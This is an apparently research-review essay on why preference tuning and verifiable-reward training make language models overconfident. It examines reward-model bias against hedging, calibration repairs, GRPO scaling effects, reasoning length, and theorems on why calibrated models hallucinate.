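Reward models learn from preference data, so the bias could come from the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a significant but small difference. But raters didn't favor emphatic certainty, as phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

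The reward model was much more biased against hedging than the raters were. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that began in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison isn't exact, because texts in the datasets differ in many ways besides hedging. But it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a slight preference among raters.

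People rely on plain statements just as much as on emphatic ones. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and chose whether to rely on each answer or look up the answer themselves. They relied on both plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. A model that learns to drop its hedges will therefore sound sure to users even if it never claims to be certain.

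Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty, but the datasets are also consistent with hedged texts losing because they are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their certainty on exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A difference as small as 5.02% against 4.47% could come entirely from raters preferring better answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need ratings of the same answer with and without a hedge.

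*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to that, although it measured whether people accepted an AI system's statements, not which ones they preferred. When the researchers hedged only wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of right ones barely changed. When the system hedged based on its own estimated uncertainty, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong statements. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% where it hedged a right statement, but the overall differences in that condition weren't statistically significant. These results suggest that people use a hedge as intended, as information about whether to accept a statement. Raters who mark down a hedged right answer may be doing the same. Preferring a confident wrong answer to a hedged one would be harder to justify, but a rater who doesn't know the right answer could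 easily do so by mistake.

### What the bias does to a language model

Leng and colleagues tested two language models before and after preference tuning: Llama3-8B, tuned with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF), and Tulu-2-7B, tuned with DPO. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The ratings were spread over the scale before tuning and clustered at the top afterward. The same happened on five other sets of questions.

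They also trained models, starting from versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. One run used ordinary PPO. A second used the same reward model but added an instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, asking the model to state its confidence, so only this run regularly gave the reward model confidence ratings to score. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without written reasoning. It includes two repaired versions, PPO-M and PPO-C, which the next part explains. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the model's average stated confidence if it is overconfident at every confidence level.

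| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |

Adding the confidence prompts led the model to state almost complete certainty on every question, with an AUROC close to chance. The same pattern appeared on the other five question sets, where accuracy and ECE added up to at least 98.8%. Both PPO runs used the same reward model, so this is good evidence that the reward model's bias can raise stated confidence.

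The effect of ordinary PPO is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that calibration was worse after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. They tested the model on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ECE fell in nine of the twelve cases. Accuracy rose in all nine, so ECE may again have fallen because the model got more questions right. AUROC rose in six cases and fell in six.

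### Two ways to repair the reward

Leng and colleagues' first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They make four versions of each preference pair: the chosen answer with high and with low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and with low confidence. They then fine-tune an existing reward model to minimize the average of

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

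The first term raises the score for high confidence on a chosen answer, and the second raises the score for low confidence on a rejected one. Neither term compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, but the retrained reward model still distinguished between them about as well as before. PPO then runs as usual with the retrained model.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

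1. Remove the confidence statement from the answer and score what remains. Call this score r.
2. Update a running average of such scores, m, by taking 90% of its old value plus 10% of the average score in the current batch.
3. Put the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Call it s.
4. Give the model a reward of r + 2.0 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 5 with full confidence, 3 with 50% confidence and 1 with none. An answer that scores −1 gets −3, −1 and 1 at the same confidence levels. Stated confidence therefore works like the size of a bet that the answer is better than average.

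Both repairs lowered ECE compared with ordinary PPO on all six sets of questions when Llama3-8B answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, Leng and colleagues report that PPO-M reduced ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy to 77.0%, which was 2.73 points above PPO with confidence prompts and 3.1 points above ordinary PPO. On CommonsenseQA, however, the repairs seem to have mostly lowered the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. AUROC stayed about the same or fell slightly there, and on the other sets it rose in some cases and fell in others. Combining the two repairs gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO.

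PPO-C also slightly reduced the model's general helpfulness, but not its correctness. The factor of 2.0 in its formula controls the strength of the adjustment. When Leng and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2.0, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.046, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.03 to 7.87. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, fell from 14.7 to 13.7. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA hardly changed.

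There is better evidence that the DPO variant improves the confidence itself. This variant adds PPO-M's two terms to the ordinary DPO loss. Leng and colleagues applied it to tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and AUROC rose in all 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72, its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19 and its accuracy rose from 57% to 62%. Llama's AUROC on the same test rose from 0.55 to 0.61, but its accuracy fell from 58% to 53%. Training Llama on the same data with ordinary DPO produced most of the same fall, so the confidence terms probably weren't the main cause.

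### What the repairs assume

Both repairs work without labels showing which answers are right, so they can be used on open-ended requests. PPO-M treats chosen answers as deserving high confidence and rejected answers as deserving low confidence. If raters chose a wrong answer because it was clear and polite, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer.

Leng and colleagues ran into this problem with mathematical data, where the chosen and rejected answers often reached the same result by different reasoning. Teaching the reward model to favor low confidence on one of them would have been misleading, so where the data included quality ratings, they kept only pairs whose ratings were far apart. This removes many doubtful pairs, but a large gap in ratings doesn't prove that one answer is right and the other wrong. Four of the twelve datasets they used had no ratings,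 so they sampled pairs from those at random.

PPO-C instead assumes that an answer scoring above the running average deserves high confidence. But that average covers many prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A right answer could fall below the average because answers to its prompt tend to score low, and PPO-C would then reward the model for expressing low confidence in it.

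Both repairs also fail to reward a model for stating 70% confidence when it has a 70% chance of being right. PPO-C's formula simplifies to m + 2s × (r − m), so the reward changes linearly with the stated confidence, s. If right answers score 3, wrong ones score −1 and the running average is 1, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 1.8. This is above the average, so the best confidence to state is 100%. With a 40% chance, the expected score is 0.6, and the best confidence to state is 0%. The formula therefore isn't a proper scoring rule, and it encourages exaggeration just as the plain distance between confidence and outcome does.

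PPO-M has a similar weakness. If raters chose a certain kind of answer 70% of the time, PPO-M's loss is lowest when stating high confidence scores 0.85 more than stating low confidence, so the model still scores highest by always stating high confidence. The repairs may have reduced ECE mainly because the models started out so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their stated confidence helped.

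### Preference collapse

Biased scores for confident wording can explain why models state high confidence, but they don't directly explain the GPT-4 result, which concerned the probabilities of answer letters. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this kind of overconfidence to preference collapse. It occurs when a tuned model favors the winning answer more strongly than people did:

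π(winner) / (π(winner) + π(loser)) > P(people prefer the winner)

Here π is the probability that the tuned model gives to an answer.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that before tuning the model was equally likely to write either. A perfectly calibrated reward model would give A a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight β on the penalty. The best possible policy then satisfies

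π(A) / π(B) = (starting ratio) × e^((R_A − R_B) / β)

DPO builds the same relationship into its loss. With a starting ratio of 1, the model's preference for A depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of people who prefer A | Model's preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 99.98% |

The model matches people's preferences only when β is 1. Developers often use much smaller values, and Leng and colleagues used 0.01 in their DPO runs. Training usually stops well before the model reaches the optimal policy, but it still moves the model towards it. The reward model in this example captured people's preferences correctly. The model became more extreme because training rewards it for choosing the more popular answer, and the penalty was too weak to counteract this.

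Majority labels can cause the same problem at an earlier stage. If developers record the 70% majority only as "A wins", the reward model's training data omit the 30% who disagreed. The model's loss on that pair is 0.36 when A's lead is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference for A, and 0.05 when the lead is 3. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the data don't keep the predicted preference at 70%.

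For a chatbot that gives one answer, always choosing A may be sensible, since it satisfies more people than choosing A 70% of the time. However, the model's probabilities then no longer reflect how close the choice was.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the tendency to favour one answer carries over to pairs that weren't in the training data, and then to the options in a multiple-choice test, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. They tested four open models tuned with RLHF or DPO on general, medical and science questions, and found that the models were clearly overconfident, with ECEs from 0.14 to 0.20. They had chosen these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and they note that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. Their main experiments measure the overconfidence and how well further fine-tuning repairs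 it, but not whether models with more preference collapse are also more overconfident, so the explanation fits the evidence but remains a hypothesis.

### Using a calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor proposed replacing the preference score with the probability that an answer is right. Their judge is a language model of about 27 billion parameters, built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads a problem and a response and gives probabilities for two options, "correct" and "incorrect". They present the options in both orders and average the results, which reduces any bias toward the first option. They then adjust the probability with a two-parameter formula, fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and use the result as the reward. The judge never sees the reference answers during training.

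To test it, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Unmodified version of the judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Checking against the reference answers | 76.9% |

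The calibrated judge worked about as well as the reference answers, and the random reward shows that training alone doesn't account for the gain. The judge's 1.3-point lead over the unmodified version, which used the same base model and calibration procedure, wasn't statistically significant. But its probabilities were clearly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074 compared with 0.141 for the unmodified version on the answers that Qwen3-1.7B produced during training. It also didn't become more generous over time, as it might have if Qwen had learned to exploit it.

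The judge's calibration was worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that Qwen mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%. Training on the same problems with reference answers gave 75.3%, but the difference wasn't significant. The judge was also overconfident about code, which it had to assess without running. All the training results come from a single run per reward, with one small model and only mathematics problems.

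A judge that estimates correctness avoids the assumption that preferred answers are right. It should also favor confident wording less, although Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't test whether hedging changes its scores. They measured how well calibrated the judge was, but not whether Qwen's own confidence became more reliable, which the reward doesn't encourage. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, answers that it scores at 0.7 are right 70% of the time, so on average its scores equal the RLVR reward, which also doesn't depend on the trained model's confidence.

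## Why does rewarding only right answers produce overconfidence?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, so the reward has no bias toward confident wording, but the resulting models are still usually overconfident. Because the reward doesn't depend on confidence, it doesn't correct the overconfidence a model starts with, and training often pushes confidence higher.

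### A lucky guess earns the full reward

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns an average RLVR reward of 0.25, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model therefore always does better by guessing, and Damani and colleagues argue that this encourages overconfident guessing. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 on average whether the model writes 10% or 100% beside it.

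This explains why RLVR doesn't teach calibration, but not why confidence would rise. RLVR makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model gives the same right answer in several attempts but states a different confidence each time. Every attempt earns the same reward, so on average the updates favor none of the numbers. Stated confidence can still change by chance, because training uses a limited number of samples, or as a side effect of changes to weights the model uses for everything it writes. In Damani and colleagues' RLVR runs, any change had to be a side effect, because the model didn't state its confidence until it was tested. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and has to be trained for.

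### How probability can settle on one response

The argument for token probabilities is more direct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, consider a single question and all the complete responses a model could write to it, including the reasoning. If π(y) is the probability of response y, the expected reward is

J = Σ π(y), summed over the right responses

They state that without an entropy term, which would reward the model for spreading its probability, any policy that maximizes J puts all its probability on one right response. Their detailed proof shows that this claim is too strong, because the reward allows such a collapse but doesn't require it. With three right responses, a policy that always writes the first has J = 1, and so does a policy that writes each a third of the time.

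Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why training with GRPO would nevertheless tend to end in collapse:

1. If the model uses one right method 40% of the time and another 20% of the time, a group of eight samples will contain 3.2 and 1.6 of them on average.
2. Every right response gets the same credit, so the more common method gets twice the total push.
3. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore grows at a rate proportional to their difference, and the larger the lead, the faster it grows.
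4. A method that becomes rare drops out of the samples. At a probability of 1%, it appears in a group of eight only about 8% of the time, so it seldom gets any credit.

They confirmed each step in a toy model with three right outputs. When all three started out equally likely, chance differences in the first samples determined which one came to dominate. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO differently and finds that it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of right responses on average, but that these ratios can still drift randomly. In both analyses, the reward does nothing to restore a right response that the model has stopped producing.

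A penalty for moving away from the base model, like the one in RLHF, should help. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the weight β on this penalty approaches zero, the best policy keeps the base model's proportions among right responses. If the base model gives three right responses 10%, 22% and 18%, and wrong ones the remaining 50%, the ideal result is 20%, 44% and 36%. Real models can't match this exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then favors whichever imperfect policy is right most often. In his example, one policy keeps the base model's proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another gives a single response 88% of its probability and is right 98% of the time. With the penalty included, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06. Many recent training runs have no penalty, including those of Ma and colleagues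 and of Damani and colleagues.

Collapse alone doesn't make a model overconfident. A model that puts all its probability on a right response is perfectly calibrated on that question, because it is completely confident and always right. It can be overconfident only if it gets some questions wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that near-certainty on the training questions carries over to similar ones, where the favored response may be wrong. This is plausible, but they don't show how far the certainty spreads.

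The argument also concerns the probability of a whole response, which can differ from the probability of its final answer. A model that can reach the answer 42 by a thousand routes gives each route a low probability, but it may still reach 42 every time. Collapse onto one route would raise the probability of the text without changing how often the model answers 42. A fully collapsed model would also state the same confidence every time it saw the question, but the argument doesn't determine whether that confidence would be 30% or 100%.

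### What happened to Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, with extended reasoning switched off. They report that the model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. PCE, or positive calibration error, is their measure of overconfidence, meant to include only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

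| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

ECE fell for both measures of confidence. Ma and colleagues introduced PCE because a rise in accuracy alone can lower ECE, and they take the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 as evidence that RLVR worsened overconfidence. However, their printed formula for PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can never be larger than ECE. The reported values contradict this, most clearly after training, when PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. They may have averaged over only the overconfident groups instead of all the answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. PCE fell for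 stated confidence, so the results don't support a general claim that overconfidence got worse.

The average confidence figures are also hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Ma and colleagues say they tracked the run on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, where the trained model got 42.5% right. With an average confidence of 0.98, its ECE would be at least 0.555, but they report 0.370. Their formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which would give nearly zero for a long solution. Averages of 0.88 and 0.98 suggest that they adjusted for length or used only some of the tokens. The rise in confidence is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

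AUROC gives a more useful comparison because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. For token probabilities, it fell on four of the five tests. For stated confidence, the average fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so after training, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. But RLVR doesn't always make confidence less informative. In a separate run on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

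### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Accuracy rose so much in these tests that it is hard to tell what happened to confidence. Damani and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they also tested their models on tasks unlike the training data. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after RLVR, using the confidence the model stated.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
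|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

On mathematics, as on HotpotQA, training made the model much more accurate and lowered its ECE. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE rose for both models. The second row is the most informative because accuracy barely moved, so the change in ECE must come from the model's confidence. Accuracy and ECE add up to 93% before training and almost exactly 100% after it, as we would expect if the model went from stating about 93% confidence on average to stating nearly 100% on every answer.

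So correctness training raises stated confidence, even on tasks where the model has not improved. But the increase was fairly small, because the base model was already very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.40. Most of the overconfidence after RLVR was there before it. The comparison covers only one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

### How GRPO's scaling can distort honest forecasts

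GRPO adds its own bias when outcomes are random. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

In one experiment, models were trained to forecast yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. In a large group of samples, half forecast 70% and half forecast 90%. The same outcome determines every sample's reward.

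| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | GRPO's value for 70% | GRPO's value for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens (70% chance) | −0.36 | −0.11 | −1 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen (30% chance) | −1.20 | −2.30 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast earns a higher average reward because the exaggerated 90% forecast is penalized heavily when the event doesn't happen. But the rewards are also further apart in that case, so GRPO, which divides by their standard deviation, shrinks the heavy penalty to the size of the small bonus for success. The 90% forecast then comes out ahead because it gets the higher reward more often. As the model moves toward 90%, the same effect favors still higher forecasts.

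In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed the forecasts to the limits of the allowed range, 1% or 99%. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec then used real experimental results to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE on new genes was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

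This result doesn't explain the overconfidence of models trained with ordinary RLVR. When each response is right or wrong and the reward is 1 or 0, the division rescales all the rewards for a question by the same factor, so right responses still score higher than wrong ones. The distortion matters when the reward depends on a forecast of something uncertain, so it could affect methods that add a calibration term to the reward, such as RLCR, which uses the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score would lead to a similar bias in forecasts of random outcomes, but they didn't train a model with it.

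### Why the answer token looks certain

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer token is nearly always close to 1. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They trained three Qwen3 models to answer everyday-knowledge questions and to decide whether a message was safe, using 500 examples per task and either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO. They took the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, with a row for the remedy they later proposed.

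| Training | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: ECE | 4B: accuracy | 4B: ECE | 8B: accuracy | 8B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 77.0% | 0.210 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 79.1% | 0.088 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 81.8% | 0.170 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| GRPO with remedy | 73.7% | 0.160 | 79.2% | 0.129 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

GRPO gave the highest accuracy, and SFT gave by far the best calibration. The models were already overconfident before GRPO and remained so afterward. Accuracy and ECE add up to 97% or 98% before GRPO and 98% or 99% after it, so ECE fell almost entirely because accuracy rose.

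The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. SFT also had an advantage because it trains calibration on these questions. Its loss on the single answer token is the logarithmic score of the probability that Yaldiz and colleagues use as confidence.

They first looked for the source of the certainty by sampling 64 responses per question from the models before GRPO training. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. GRPO can only make sampled responses more or less likely, so it had few better-calibrated responses to reinforce.

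Second, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the answer token is an "extraction step" in which the model copies the conclusion of its reasoning, and that the token's probability measures how clearly the text points to that conclusion.

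The answer token's probability is P(answer | question, reasoning), while a user wants to know how likely the answer is given only the question. If the reasoning leads to B in seven of ten attempts and to C in the other three, each response may still give its own answer 99% probability. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model writes, so it shows up as disagreement between samples and not in the answer token's probability.

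One remedy trains the answer token separately, while GRPO adjusts the rest of the response as usual. An extra loss pushes the answer token's probability toward 1 if the answer is right and toward an equal split between the options if it is wrong. The target for wrong answers is an equal split instead of zero so that the model won't write an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

ECE was lower than with ordinary GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and test. Accuracy was higher in eight and lower in four, with a largest loss of 2.7 points. SFT still had the lower ECE in nine of the twelve. One likely reason is that the remedy isn't a proper scoring rule. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p and there are C options, the loss is lowest when the token's probability is

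p + (1 − p) / C

When a model has two options and a 60% chance of being right, it scores best with 80% confidence. The remedy therefore reduces extreme overconfidence but still trains the model to be more confident than it should be.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Models' stated confidence is often better calibrated when they reason, despite the certainty of the answer token. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models from the same families. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The printed results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical throughout, so one set is probably a copying error. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the advantage. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate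 than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely in reasoning models. These results are compatible with the evidence that RLVR raises confidence, because both studies compared finished reasoning models with finished chat models and didn't measure the same model before and after RLVR.

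Yoon and colleagues also have evidence that the reasoning itself helps. They gave the chat model GLM-4 three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to imitate, without further training. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy barely changed. They also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to remove the alternatives it had considered and the points where it had changed course. Its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, again with almost no change in accuracy.

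Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that a model commits to a hypothesis in its first few words and then mostly writes text that supports it, so its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same. Reasoning that seriously considers alternatives would avoid this. Their explanation fits the editing test, but their own experiment is poor evidence for it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and predicted that too much reasoning would make calibration worse, but the model's ECE fell from 0.104 with a light reasoning budget to 0.015 with the heaviest. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

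Making a model reason for longer doesn't reliably improve its calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added "Wait" to the end of the models' reasoning to make them continue. Damani and colleagues modestly improved the calibration of their HotpotQA-trained RLVR model by telling it to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar tasks.

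The best-known negative result comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Flash read statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and guessed whether the scientists had marked their confidence as low, medium, high or very high. With larger thinking budgets, the model increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites this as evidence that extended reasoning worsens calibration, but the experiment measured how well the model predicted other people's confidence, not how well it judged its own answers.

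Expressions of doubt in the reasoning aren't a reliable guide to correctness either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyzed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think at length makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often. These acknowledgments were often unrelated to whether the answer was right, or were associated with wrong answers. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of the link between token probabilities in the reasoning and correctness comes from the length of the reasoning, since shorter chains are more often right.

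## Must a calibrated language model sometimes state falsehoods?

In one sense of calibration, a calibrated base model must sometimes state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that such a model will hallucinate, or write plausible but false statements, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data. Their theorem concerns how often a model writes each statement, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. A model can avoid these falsehoods by saying "I don't know" and still have well-calibrated stated confidence.

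### Two senses of calibration

ECE and similar measures compare a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. Kalai and Vempala compare two other quantities: how often the model would write a statement when generating text freely, and how often that statement occurs in the kind of text it learned from. The model is calibrated if, for every probability z,

average of p(y), over all statements y with g(y) = z, equals z

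Here g(y) is the probability that the model writes statement y, and p(y) is the statement's probability in the source text. The definition applies to statements rather than tokens because one fact can have many wordings. Trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated token by token, but they mostly write gibberish.

The two senses overlap when a base model answers a question that has one right answer. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. Any date it picks will be right about 0.3% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it writes a date, that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The falsehood comes from giving an answer that has almost no chance of being right, not from inaccurate probabilities.

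### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but a model that writes whole posts about people's lunches will describe meals that nobody ate. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

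The argument begins with an estimate of how much the training data leave out. Suppose the data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data don't contain that birthday. So about 20% of new mentions from the same source should be of birthdays missing from the data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953.

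A calibrated model has to give roughly the same 20% of its output to birthdays it hasn't seen, but it can't tell which of the possible dates are right, so nearly all of that output is false. With at least 99% probability over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ one-off rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7 / √n

The one-off rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures, from 0 to 1, how far the model's distribution is from a calibrated one. The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

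The bound can't be made much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that usually repeats facts from its training data but, at the one-off rate, picks a random unseen statement instead. Its hallucination rate is therefore no higher than the one-off rate.

The theorem makes the model's task easier by assuming that the training data contain no errors and that each document contains at most one fact. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, an assumption that later researchers have challenged.

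A model can predict text fairly well and still rarely hallucinate, despite what the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests. They give the example of an imaginary model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the rest of the time. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its logarithmic penalty is at most about 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is little for a long document. Calibration, unlike a fairly low penalty, does force a model to hallucinate when there are many one-off facts.

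### Is this response valid?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compared writing a response with the easier task of deciding whether a given response is valid.

They imagine a test in which half the responses come from the training source, which contains only valid text, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a response as valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. For any model,

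err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.
- err_iiv is the share of responses it misclassifies in the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones. When there are many questions, it is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones.
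- δ is the miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source text that lie above the probability threshold of 1/|E|.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake separately:

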